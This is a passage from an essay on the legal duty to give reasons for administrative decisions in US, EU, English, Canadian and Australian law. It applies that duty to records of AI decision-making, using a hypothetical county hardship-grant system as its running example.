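An agency can therefore lose because of something it left out, even if everything it wrote was true. Some records of AI decisions don't reveal such omissions. The bank's SHAP figures, for example, could not show that the bank never considered a smaller loan, because an option that never entered the calculation has no figure. To find this kind of omission, a reader needs a list of the options the decision-maker considered and some independent idea of what else was possible.

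The Court repeated that it would uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it could reasonably work out how the agency had reached it.

### Can an election be a reason?

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four justices in the minority on detachable belts, thought NHTSA's explanation "by no means a model" but adequate. NHTSA had accepted that belt use would probably rise a little and had decided that the gain was not worth the money. Rehnquist suspected that the agency's change of view was related to the election of a new president from another party. He considered a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing the costs and benefits of a programme, as long as the agency stayed within the law. New officials, he thought, might worry more than their predecessors about public resistance.

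This position has considerable merit, since voters who change the government presumably expect its policies to change, and the same evidence can support more than one policy. But Rehnquist also agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it had dropped airbags and non-detachable belts, because it had given "no explanation at all." On his view, an election can justify weighing a consideration differently but not ignoring it.

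Officials who take over from an AI system might have an even stronger claim to reconsider how competing goals should be weighed. Nobody elected the system, and the balance it struck between saving money and relieving hardship may never have been a policy that anyone deliberately chose.

The case went back to the Department of Transportation, and the outcome changed, as it had not after the first *Chenery* ruling. A Department of Justice brief describes a new Standard 208 that required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. Carmakers could still choose between automatic belts and airbags, according to another Department of Justice brief, so the new standard was not the airbags-only rule that NHTSA had failed to discuss.

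### What a successor has to explain

*State Farm* required a "reasoned analysis" from an agency that changes course, but lower courts disagreed about how much analysis was enough. The federal appeals court in New York thought an agency had to show why its original reasons no longer settled the matter and why the new rule served the statute at least as well as the old one. The Supreme Court rejected that test by five votes to four in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009).

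The case concerned swearing on radio and television, where federal law bans indecent language. For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had allowed a single swear word if the speaker used it only as an exclamation, but it abandoned this approach in 2004 after the singer Bono swore at an awards ceremony. It then found two earlier Fox broadcasts indecent, though it imposed no penalty, and the broadcasters challenged the new policy.

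Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, set out what an agency must do to change a policy. It must show that it knows it is changing the policy, so it can't depart from the old one silently or ignore rules still in force. The new policy must be lawful and supported by good reasons, and the agency must believe it is better, which a deliberate change is normally enough to show. But the agency does not have to persuade a court that its new reasons are better than the old ones.

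An agency that changes a policy sometimes owes a fuller explanation. Scalia's two examples were a new policy that rests on factual findings contradicting those behind the old one, and an old policy that has created serious reliance interests. The agency owes the fuller explanation because it is disregarding facts, or people's circumstances, that the old policy rested on or produced, not merely because it changed the policy.

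The FCC met this standard. It had openly declared its earlier rulings "no longer good law" and had sensible reasons for the change, such as the growing ease of bleeping out a word. It had no study showing that a single swear word harms children, but the Court did not require one, because nobody could run a controlled trial that exposed some children to bad language for years. NHTSA could readily have obtained better evidence on seat belts.

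Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, wanted the FCC to explain why its earlier policy was no longer sound. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote, took a middle position. According to LexPlug's summary for law students, *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.*, he thought an agency must explain why it now rejects the considerations behind its first policy and cannot ignore its earlier findings of fact. He sided with the FCC because its old policy had rested on a reading of a court decision rather than on findings of fact.

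This disagreement matters a great deal if the old reasons are missing. Under the New York court's test, officials who could not discover why a policy existed could hardly have explained why those reasons no longer applied, and might have had to keep the policy. Under *Fox*, they may change it for good reasons of their own.

The Supreme Court enforced limits on this freedom against the Department of Labor in *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016). Since 1978 the department had treated service advisors, who sell repairs at car dealerships, as exempt from the law on overtime pay. In 2008 it proposed a rule confirming the exemption, but its final rule in 2011 rejected it. The department wrote that the statute did not exempt these workers and that its reading was "reasonable", but it did not explain why the exemption should apply to employees who sell cars and not to those who sell services.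 It noted a trade association's comment that dealers had relied on the old position, but did not answer it.

Dealers and their staff had negotiated pay on that basis for decades, and some dealers now faced large claims for back pay. The Court said that a brief explanation might be enough elsewhere but not here. It sent the case back for a lower court to interpret the statute without giving controlling weight to the 2011 rule. Losing that weight was a real penalty for the agency while *Chevron* still applied. Open Casebook's *Judicial Review of Agency Decisions (APA Section 706)* explains that even after *Loper Bright*, courts check that agencies have used "reasoned decisionmaking" where Congress left them a choice.

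*Encino* concerned a long-standing practice, not an earlier formal rule. If the same law applied to an AI system that had made consistent grant decisions for six years, a successor might therefore also have to explain abandoning that pattern.

In 2025 the Court named these requirements the change-in-position doctrine in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. Two companies that wanted to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told them what evidence to submit and then rejected their applications for lacking something else, which they called a "surprise switcheroo". A federal appeals court agreed, but Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that the justices unanimously threw out its decision.

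The justices' main reason was that the FDA had never taken a position clear enough to depart from. The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) describes an FDA guidance document that opened with a prominent warning that companies could use other approaches, and distinguished what the law "requires" from what the FDA "recommends". According to The National Law Review, the justices thought the lower court had been too eager to find a definite position in guidance that was ambiguous and full of caveats. The Court also narrowed what counts as reliance. As quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), it said that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest".

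### When the old reasons are missing

In these cases the old record helps determine what the new decision must address. NHTSA had to discuss airbags in 1981 because it had found in 1977 that they worked, and non-detachable belts because it had called one such belt safe in 1978. If its files had contained only the text of the rule, the insurers would have had much less to base their arguments on.

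A poor record can therefore make reversal easier. Under *Fox*, an agency must explain a change more fully when its new findings contradict old ones, so a change is easier to justify when the old file contains no findings. The FCC's earlier leniency rested only on staff rulings and passing remarks by the Commission, which made it easier to disown. In *Wages*, the FDA's guidance was so vague that the companies had no firm position to hold the agency to. An agency that wants its policy to survive the next election thus has a reason to record detailed findings, and perhaps to record more than it believes.

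But a poor record does not remove reliance interests. The car dealers in *Encino* had built their pay plans around the department's position, whatever its original reasons were. Under *State Farm*, courts also presume that a settled policy reflects the agency's informed judgment, and a successor with no file will find it hard to rebut that presumption. Officials also cannot easily show that they know they are changing a policy if they cannot tell whether there was one. If somebody had ordered the county's system to refuse more self-employed applicants, the officials would be reversing a policy, but if an update had broken something, they would be correcting a fault.

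A good record can also make reversal easier. NHTSA had recorded in 1977 that it expected airbags in 60% of new cars, so in 1981 it could point to the exact assumption that had failed. Suppose the county's system had recorded that it began asking self-employed applicants for a year's accounts because an audit of 200 grants had found 30 false claims. The officials could repeat the audit. If they found only two false claims, they could drop the requirement and give a convincing reason. If they found 40, they would probably keep it. Without the record, they could still drop the requirement as a burden on honest people, and a court might well accept that reason, but they would then learn about the fraud only when it came back.

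None of these cases involved a predecessor whose reasons had disappeared entirely, so how a court would treat such a case is uncertain. As I read the law, missing reasons would often make a change easier to defend, except where many people have relied on the old policy. They also make the change more likely to be a mistake.

### How demanding the standard is now

Recent decisions have been mixed. *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) concerned a federal plan to reduce air pollution that drifts from one state to another. During the public consultation, critics asked whether the plan's emission limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. The Court put the plan on hold while the lawsuit continued. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court thought the agency had probably acted arbitrarily by not adequately answering that comment. The vote was five to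 four, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the dissenters, doubted that the supposed error had affected the plan at all.

A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to be much less exacting. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil from a remote part of Utah, after producing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court faulted the report for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts should give agencies substantial deference over what such reports cover and in how much detail.

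The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to. In *Ohio*, critics had questioned an assumption on which the whole plan might depend. In *Seven County*, the dispute was over how far a report had to follow the effects of other people's projects, under a statute that requires agencies to study environmental harm but not to avoid it. Even so, an agency would struggle to predict which treatment it will get. *Wages* makes prediction harder, because the FDA had not considered marketing plans that the companies sent in. SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* records that the appeals court had used the wrong test to decide whether this omission was harmless, and had to reconsider the question.

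Length does not decide these cases. A language model could produce 3,600 pages for every hardship grant and still leave the important objection unanswered.

The standard could also become weaker. Pierce points out that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. In 1935, the last time the Court had applied the arbitrariness test before Congress passed the Act, it upheld a decision based on a justification that the agency might have had. Several current justices prefer to follow statutory text closely, and Wildermuth (2026), in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*, finds that the Court increasingly reads the Act in light of cases from the period when Congress wrote it. Pierce thinks the justices could use that approach to make a good case for overruling *State Farm*.

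He hopes they will not. New presidents now often try to reverse their predecessors' policies completely, and he thinks the economy and society would suffer if they could do so every four or eight years without reasons and evidence. He would even extend the duty to the President, to whom the Act does not apply. His argument depends more on a prediction about the harm of constant reversals than on the Act's wording, so it may not persuade a judge who thinks the wording settles the matter.

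People designing records for AI decisions can adopt the present requirements without waiting for the Court to choose, because the answers would help a successor even if no judge ever asked for them.

| What American courts look for | Question for an AI's decision record |
|---|---|
| Only factors the law allows | Which factors affected the result, and does the law permit each one? |
| Attention to every important aspect | Which alternatives did the system reject, and is an obvious one missing? |
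| An explanation that fits the evidence | What evidence supports each finding, and what evidence points the other way? |
| A rational link between facts and choice | Can a reader get from these facts to this result without guessing? |
| Awareness of a change in policy | When did the policy change, what was it before, and who or what changed it? |
| An answer to earlier findings | Which past findings does the new decision contradict, and on what evidence? |
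| Attention to reliance interests | Who had arranged their affairs around the old policy, and what would they lose? |
| A reply to serious objections | Which objections would undermine the decision if true, and what is the answer to each? |

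## The duty to state reasons in the European Union and other systems

In the United States, the duty to explain a decision rests mostly on how judges interpret a short phrase in a statute, and their interpretation could change. The European Union put its duty in its founding treaties. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that "Legal acts shall state the reasons on which they are based". The Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal status as the treaties, and its Article 41(2)(c) includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons" in a wider right to good administration.

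In *Article 41*, a commentary on the Charter, Craig (2021) notes that the treaty duty to give reasons goes back to the Treaty of Rome and has always covered legislation as well as administrative decisions. Article 41 names only the EU's own institutions and agencies. But the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats good administration as a general principle of law that also binds national authorities when they act within the scope of EU law. If a European county paid hardship grants entirely under national rules, its duty to explain them would come from national law.

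### What counts as a clear reason

The Court of Justice set out the usual test in *Sytraval* (Case C-367/95 P, 1998). A statement of reasons must disclose the institution's reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion", so that the people concerned can learn why it acted and a court can review what it did. The detail required depends on the measure, the kind of reasons given and how much the people affected need an explanation. The statement need not cover every relevant fact and point of law, because judges read it together with its context and the rules on the subject. Delsignore and Ramajoli (2021), in *The 'Weakening' of the Duty to Give Reasons in Italy*, add that reasons help people to accept the administration's point of view. An explanation that someone unfamiliar with the file can follow would usually help a later official too.

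The test is flexible enough to produce quite different results. In *Case C-122/94*, the Court of Justice held that an institution that has made its essential objective clear need not justify each technical choice. Yet in *Case C-41/93*, the Court annulled a decision by the Commission, the EU's executive, approving German restrictions on the chemical pentachlorophenol. The Commission had described the restrictions and said they met the treaty's conditions, but had not explained why.

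In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the Court held that institutions with wide discretion may have to be more careful about reasons. The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope for research. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a manufacturer in the Community made an equivalent. Customs officials first let the microscope in free, then demanded 31,110 marks in duty, and in 1983 the Commission decided that a Philips model was equivalent. Its decision only repeated the wording of an earlier one. The university could not tell from this whether the Commission had made a mistake, and the Court declared the decision invalid.

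The Court accepted that the Commission needed discretion over such technical questions, but said that this made procedural guarantees even more important. The Commission admitted that it had always followed its group of experts because it had no other source of information about the instruments. Nothing showed that the experts knew the relevant sciences or had consulted anyone who did, and the university had no chance to put its case to them. An agency that accepted every recommendation of an AI system because nobody on its staff could assess them could be criticized on much the same grounds.

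Sometimes the statement of reasons must also answer the arguments of the person it affects. *Elf Aquitaine SA v European Commission* (2011) arose from a cartel in an industrial chemical. The Commission fined France's Elf Aquitaine and its subsidiary 45 million euros jointly. It presumed that Elf Aquitaine controlled the subsidiary because it held 98% of the shares, and it dismissed the company's arguments to the contrary as "assertions". The Court of Justice of the European Union thought the Commission's own reply was little more than bald assertions and denials. Companies are entitled to rebut the presumption, but they could not do so in practice if the Commission never had to say why a rebuttal had failed. The Court annulled the decision as far as it held Elf Aquitaine responsible and rejected the subsidiary's appeal, according to its press release, *Pressemitteilung Nr. 101/11* (2011).

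The same judgment allows brief reasons for a decision that follows a well-established line of decisions, but requires a fuller account when a decision goes appreciably further than earlier ones. On that approach, the county's AI system could have given short, standard reasons while it followed its usual practice. It would have had to give a fuller explanation in the third year, when it began refusing self-employed applicants twice as often.

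Detailed reasons may still lack supporting evidence. The EU had frozen the funds of Yassin Kadi because a United Nations committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that reasons for such measures must be "individual, specific and concrete". The case note *Commission v. Kadi* reports that most of the reasons given were specific enough for Kadi to defend himself. But when he denied the allegations, the authorities produced no information or evidence to support them, and the Court upheld the annulment of his listing. A successor would have similar difficulty checking a record that gave precise reasons for a refusal but did not say where the evidence was.

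### Inadequate reasons and wrong decisions

In *Sytraval* the Court also distinguished decisions that lack reasons from decisions that are wrong. The French post office had set up a company, Sécuripost, to transport its cash and had seconded more than 220 officials to it. In 1989 competitors complained to the Commission that Sécuripost was receiving illegal state aid. The Commission rejected the complaint at the end of 1993, and a lower EU court annulled the rejection because the reasons were inadequate.

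The Court of Justice thought the lower court had partly confused the two questions. The lower court had said, for example, that the Commission should have compared Sécuripost's rent with what competitors paid, and the interest on a loan of 15 million francs with the market rate. These were criticisms of the investigation. Failing to make the comparisons might have led the Commission to the wrong answer, but it did not mean the Commission had failed to state its reasoning.

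Two other criticisms did concern the Commission's reasons. The competitors had objected that Sécuripost could send officials back to the post office without paying them redundancy compensation, and the Commission had not answered this objection. The Commission had also acknowledged that the company paid no unemployment insurance contributions for these officials, but had not adequately explained why this was not aid. The Court held that these gaps were enough to annul the decision.

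In EU law, inadequate reasons infringe an essential procedural requirement, and judges must raise the defect even if no party does. They consider an error on the merits only if the applicant argues it. An institution can therefore lose a case even though its decision was correct. American judges usually examine the reasons and the merits together under arbitrary-and-capricious review. NHTSA did not discuss airbags, for instance, which was both a gap in its explanation and a failure to consider an important part of the problem.

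The EU distinction would help the county's officials sort old refusals. If a refusal is based on a false income figure, they can correct the figure and decide again. They cannot yet tell whether anything needs correcting when a refusal doesn't include the system's reason for rejecting an applicant's accounts.

The Court also limited what an institution has to answer. The lower court had wanted the Commission to deal with objections that the competitors who complained would certainly have raised if they had seen the evidence. The Court of Justice rejected that requirement and said the Commission could ignore points that were plainly irrelevant or secondary. The Commission still had to investigate diligently and impartially, which might mean looking at matters that nobody had mentioned. An AI system that replied carefully to each applicant's arguments could satisfy the duty to state reasons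 and still breach this duty to investigate.

The reasons should normally reach the person at the same time as the decision, because the person may need them to decide whether to sue. In *Elf Aquitaine* the Court said that an institution cannot make up for missing reasons by letting the person learn them during the lawsuit. An institution may still clarify in court a reason it has already given, much as the American banking official in *Camp v. Pitts* could expand on his brief explanation. Changing the reasons internally after the decision is adopted can also be unlawful. A case summary on Lexploria, a database of European judgments, lists such a change to a cartel decision as an illegality.

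### Redoing an annulled decision

When a challenge succeeds, Article 264 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Court to declare the act void. The annulment is normally retroactive. In a state aid case on Lexploria, a court annulled the Commission's approval of a subsidy, and the subsidy was then treated as if that approval had never been given. If retroactive annulment would cause too much disruption, the Court can keep some of the act's effects in force.

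Article 266 then requires the institution to take "the necessary measures to comply with the judgment". The institution, not the court, writes the new decision. It must consider the judges' reasoning as well as their ruling, and can usually resume the procedure at the point where the error occurred. If only the statement of reasons was defective, the institution may reach the same result and explain it properly, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after the first *Chenery* ruling.

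But the institution may no longer have the power to decide. In *Aquind Ltd and Others v ACER* (2023), companies wanted an exemption from EU rules for an electricity cable between Britain and France. By the time the appeal board of the EU's energy agency took up the case again, Britain had left the Union, and the board declared that it no longer had the authority to rule on the request. The General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, dismissed the companies' challenge. *Commission v McBride and Others* (2016) raised a related problem in fisheries, where the legal basis for the Commission's original refusals had disappeared before it decided again. A county that switched off an AI system and abolished the grant scheme at the same time could similarly be left without the power to decide again.

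A successful challenge also does not reopen other people's cases. Another summary on Lexploria describes a group of companies that the Commission had fined in similar decisions after a single procedure. Some sued and won. The Commission did not have to reconsider the fines of those that had missed the deadline, because people must eventually be able to rely on a decision as final. One refused applicant might therefore win against the county over a missing reason while thousands of refusals with the same defect stood. Its successors could still correct those refusals if they found them.

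### The American and European duties compared

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Mainly a 1946 statute and court rulings, which Congress or the courts can change | The treaties and the Charter, which are much harder to amend |
| Legislation | Agencies must explain their rules, but Congress need not explain its statutes | Regulations and directives must state reasons, usually in numbered recitals before the rules |
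| Timing | Courts hold an agency to the reasons it gave when it acted, but may ask it to explain them further | Reasons should reach the person with the decision, and an institution cannot supply missing ones in court |
| Remedy | Remand, often with vacatur | The Court declares the act void, normally from the start, and the institution must comply with the judgment |

The European duty to explain legislation is relevant to AI because a system that decides thousands of cases also applies general policies, in the form of instructions, thresholds and training. The change in how the county treated self-employed people probably came from one of these rather than from anything in a particular application. If the county had to state reasons for each change to the system, as the EU must for each new regulation, officials might find the answer in a single document instead of searching thousands of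 refusals. The document might still contain little useful detail, since a recital can be vague and the Court does not require a reason for every technical choice.

### England, Canada and Australia

English common law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed this in *Doody* (1993), but also held that fairness can require reasons in a particular case. It required them in *Doody* because prisoners serving mandatory life sentences had no other way of finding out how the Home Secretary had decided the minimum time they should serve as punishment. Many statutes also require particular bodies to give reasons.

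When the law requires reasons, English judges are wary of those given late. In *Ermakov* (1995), a London council had refused to house a homeless family, and an official later swore that the real reasons were different from those in the council's letter. The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on the new reasons, saying that later evidence should generally be used for "elucidation not fundamental alteration". The official may well have been telling the truth, so anyone who took over the family's file would still want to see the correction, as with Nielsen's memorandum on DACA.

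Canadian judges begin their review of a decision with the reasons given for it. *Vavilov* (2019) concerned a man born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for children of diplomats and other representatives or employees of foreign governments. The Registrar had relied on an analyst's report, which the Supreme Court treated as the reasons for the decision. The Court found that the analyst had not addressed strong evidence in the statute and earlier cases that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges and immunities.

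Under *Vavilov*, the reasoning must be internally coherent, and the facts and the law must justify it. The reasons must explain more when the consequences for the person are severe. Judges may not uphold a decision by supplying a better justification. But the Court saw no point in sending Vavilov's case back to the Registrar, because only one answer was reasonable. This avoids the wasted remands that critics of *Chenery* complain about.

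Under an Australian federal statute of 1977, people affected by many kinds of federal decision can request a written statement of reasons, which the official must generally supply within 28 days. The statement must set out the findings on material questions of fact, refer to the evidence for them and give the reasons for the decision. A computer could check whether a record contained each of these items, though not whether they were true. But an Australian official might not write the statement until somebody asks for it, and would then rely on memory and the file. An AI system that made the decision may have been replaced by then. An AI's records would therefore need to contain the items Australian law requires, but be produced with the decision, as the European rule requires.

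### Does the duty work for AI?

Fink and Finck (2022), in *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, consider how the EU duty to state reasons applies when officials rely on AI to inform their decisions. They conclude that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves some aspects unclear, and that neither EU data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps.

One difficulty is deciding how far back an explanation has to go. Fink and Gentile (2023), in *Article 41*, imagine that an AI system labels a traveller a security risk and a border officer refuses entry. If the officer cannot find out which factors produced the label, the explanation cannot go beyond "because the AI system said so". They think this does not meet the standards of Article 41.

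The Munich case supports them, since the Commission could not adopt its experts' conclusion without giving the scientific reasons for it. But an agency's lawyers might reply that the calculations inside a model are technical choices, and that the Court does not require reasons for each one. Whether it requires them could depend on what the calculation determines. How a program compresses a passport image is surely a technical matter, but treating travel to a certain country as a sign of danger is a judgment about people, and the traveller has a strong interest in knowing about it.

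Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, are more optimistic. They start from the duty of care, under which an administration must base its decision on all the relevant information and show that the information was accurate, reliable and consistent. They argue that a decision made with AI therefore needs more complete reasons than an ordinary one. The statement of reasons should disclose that AI was used, identify the data the system used in that case, and explain how it processed them and how its output influenced the result. The system would also have to log its operations in a form that reveals any tampering.

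Galetta and Hofmann have less confidence in general descriptions of software. French law allows a person to ask which criteria an administrative algorithm used and what weight it gave them. They find the early experience with this law unpromising, because understanding the system may not help people understand their own case. They also warn about software that looks at an AI's output and reconstructs a possible reason for it, because the considerations that influenced the decision may differ from those the software has learned to treat as legitimate.

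Their proposal would solve part of the county's problem. Suppose officials learned from the logs that the system had begun to use a tax database in the third year. They could check whether the database was accurate and whether the law allowed its use. But they might still not know why the system treated an irregular income as a ground for refusal. Galetta and Hofmann want the record to show how the system weighted its data, though they accept that establishing this is impossible in principle with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Their argument is therefore stronger for recording the facts behind a decision than for recording how the system got from those facts to the result.

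*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines laws that programs are meant to apply. Its example is an EU rule on lorry drivers' hours, which digital recorders in the lorries apply. A legislature can write such a law in a formal language to avoid ambiguity. But non-experts may then be unable to read it, and the program's decisions may come without explicit reasons even though the program follows explicit rules. A programmer could trace every step that led to a driver's fine without finding the purpose of the rule.

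### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Fink and Gentile, like Galetta and Hofmann, were writing about a draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The final version added a right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies to decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk AI system and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits, so Article 86 would probably cover hardship grants. It does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

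It is less clear when the right begins. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for the others. Article 86 is outside the chapter containing those duties, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in that chapter. A public body could therefore argue that nobody can claim an explanation until December 2027.

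MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* argues that the wording does not adequately address AI's part in individual decisions, and that courts should read it together with the Charter's rights to good administration and an effective remedy. Otherwise, a council that refused a grant might say that an official had "considered a risk score" and claim to have described the system's role. The Charter would also require the council to say why it refused the grant. Data protection law offers another route, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the Court of Justice recognised a right to have certain automated decisions explained. But Loredan's *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (2026) describes the right to an explanation as still controversial.

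The main weakness of Article 86 for a successor is that it requires an explanation only when an affected person asks for one. Few of the people the county refused would have asked, and those who received a grant would have had no reason to. The officials would therefore inherit explanations only for the refusals that somebody had questioned, with none for the grants that the system should not have paid.

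## What happens when institutions are made to give reasons

A duty to explain every decision would leave a successor with many more explanations than a right to request them would, but they may not be very useful if nobody wrote them with care. Lawmakers generally assume that people who must explain their decisions make them more carefully and leave better records. Psychologists have tested with volunteers how having to explain a decision affects judgment, and legal scholars have studied what American agencies and online platforms do under such duties.

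### Expecting to explain and being asked afterwards

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the laboratory evidence in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). In a typical experiment, researchers told some volunteers that they would have to justify a judgment to somebody, told others nothing, and compared the results. Having to justify a judgment did not generally improve it. It was most likely to encourage careful, self-critical thinking when people knew about it before forming an opinion and did not know what their audience thought. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and about how people had reached their judgment.

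An experiment Tetlock published in 1983 shows why the timing matters. Volunteers read the evidence from a murder case, some with the incriminating evidence first and others with it last, and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first, but those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. Volunteers who learned this after reading the evidence but before giving a verdict made the same mistake as those who never expected to justify it.

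People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments that support their position. Both can happen in government. In the census case, Wilbur Ross's staff responded to the duty to give reasons by finding a reason for the citizenship question rather than reconsidering it.

The law does get the timing right, because officials know in advance that they will have to explain themselves. *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) cites the legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld's argument that strict judicial review discourages agency staff from relying carelessly on rules of thumb. The argument is plausible, but the laboratory evidence for it comes from volunteers doing short tasks with no career at stake. Those experiments are better evidence that timing matters than of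 how much a legal duty improves real decisions.

The duty would improve the thinking of an AI system's operators only if they knew beforehand that somebody would question their choice of instructions and thresholds. Experiments on people can't settle whether a language model itself decides differently when it must give reasons.

### How often agencies lose, and to whom

American agencies have good reason to expect courts to question their decisions. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) studied appeals court cases about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Phillips and Moffa report that judges in those cases voted against the agency about 36% of the time when its decision was challenged as arbitrary. They also report that Jason Czarnezki found courts overruled the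 EPA in 31% of 93 cases from 2003 to 2005, and that Moffa found about 45% of a selection of challenged EPA rules from 1972 to 2022 failed.

These figures are hard to compare, because one counts judges' votes and the others count decisions or rules. They also cover only decisions that someone challenged in court, so they don't show that a third of all agency actions are arbitrary. Agencies can also lose on grounds other than poor reasons. *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (Wagner 2012) cites an estimate that courts vacate nearly 40% of the rules they strike down because the agency did not adequately explain or document its reasoning.

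Agencies have responded by explaining more. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission published a 209-page rule requiring companies to disclose more about buying back their own shares, and 179 of those pages justified the change and answered comments. A federal appeals court took 26 pages to find the rule arbitrary, partly because the Commission had not shown that improperly motivated buybacks were a genuine problem. Phillips and Moffa think the Commission's staff could easily have answered the court from their internal papers.

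Moffa's earlier research found no significant link between the length of a rule's published explanation and its chances in court. This suggests that an agency can't protect a rule just by writing a longer explanation. The extra length may still help, because agencies probably write most about the rules they expect to have to defend, and those rules might do even worse with a shorter explanation.

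The outcome also depends on who is judging. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles, 2009) reports results from 653 cases decided between 1996 and 2006. It generally classes an agency's decision as liberal if a company challenged it, and as conservative if a union or public-interest group did. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted to uphold 72% of the liberal decisions and 55% of the conservative ones. Judges appointed by Republican presidents voted to uphold 58% of the liberal decisions and 72% of the conservative ones.

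The gap was widest when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. Panels of three Democratic appointees upheld liberal decisions 43 percentage points more often than conservative ones, while panels of three Republican appointees upheld liberal decisions 29 points less often than conservative ones. Most of the difference disappeared on mixed panels. Since courts assign judges to panels at random, whether a court finds an agency's reasons adequate depends partly on chance.

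The study covers only two agencies over about a decade. Classifying a decision by who challenged it is also crude, although Miles and Sunstein read every case and corrected the classification where it seemed wrong. About 94% of the labour board's decisions counted as liberal, so the comparison depends heavily on the EPA. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain away, because it largely disappears when one judge from the other side joins the panel. Miles and Sunstein thought the pattern might justify less searching review.

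Changing the legal test may not help much. *Deference Realities* (2026) used language models to analyse court decisions and found no consistent association between how much deference the law required and how often agencies won. One possible explanation is that agencies take bolder decisions when they expect lenient judges, which would keep their success rate about the same.

Members of a body that checks an AI's reasons would probably have similar disagreements. Some reviewers of the county's grants would worry most about fraud and others about hardship, so they could disagree about whether the reasons for the same refusal were good enough. Putting both kinds of reviewer on each panel would be a simple precaution.

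### After an agency loses

Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, questioned the common assumption that a court's ruling controls what an agency does next in the same case. They followed up remanded cases and found that the challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission's second *Chenery* order, which gave better reasons for the same result, was therefore not unusual. But challengers obtained major changes often enough that Justice Jackson's complaint that remand is a hopeless formality is not true in general.

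Wagner is more pessimistic. She examined all 90 of the EPA's rules on toxic air emissions under one part of the Clean Air Act. Courts had reviewed only 8% of them, about seven rules. Public-interest groups won virtually all the cases they brought, but the EPA had not issued revised versions of most of the vacated rules, and it sometimes ignored the rulings or read them narrowly. Industry took part in making far more of the rules than public-interest groups did. Most of the rules came out of discussions between only the EPA and the companies it regulated.

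If agencies write reasons to protect themselves from lawsuits, their records will mostly address whoever can afford to sue. A later official could find ten careful pages about the cost of a filter and very little about the people living near the factory. Wagner's sample comes from a single, technical programme where companies have an unusually large advantage in knowledge and money. But applicants for small grants are even less able to sue than environmental groups are.

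Agencies vary widely in how quickly they act after losing in court. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, hypothesize that agencies have almost as much freedom after a remand as before it, unless a court sets a specific deadline, and that they move faster when the sitting president likes the policy. They support these hypotheses with case studies rather than a systematic count.

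In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. Most of the electric utilities that had sued then asked the lower court to leave the rule in force, because they had already invested in equipment to comply with it. The EPA issued a new decision early in 2016, near the end of President Obama's second term. It could act that quickly because its record already contained a detailed comparison of costs and benefits. By contrast, the agency delayed its answer to a petition to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos so many times that a court ordered it to decide by March 2017.

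The power-plant case is encouraging for anyone who keeps records for successors, because EPA staff could use cost data collected for another purpose to repair the decision after a court found fault with it. The county's four officials could do something similar if the AI system had stored the evidence behind its refusals, even if they disagreed with its reasons.

### Does giving reasons slow agencies down?

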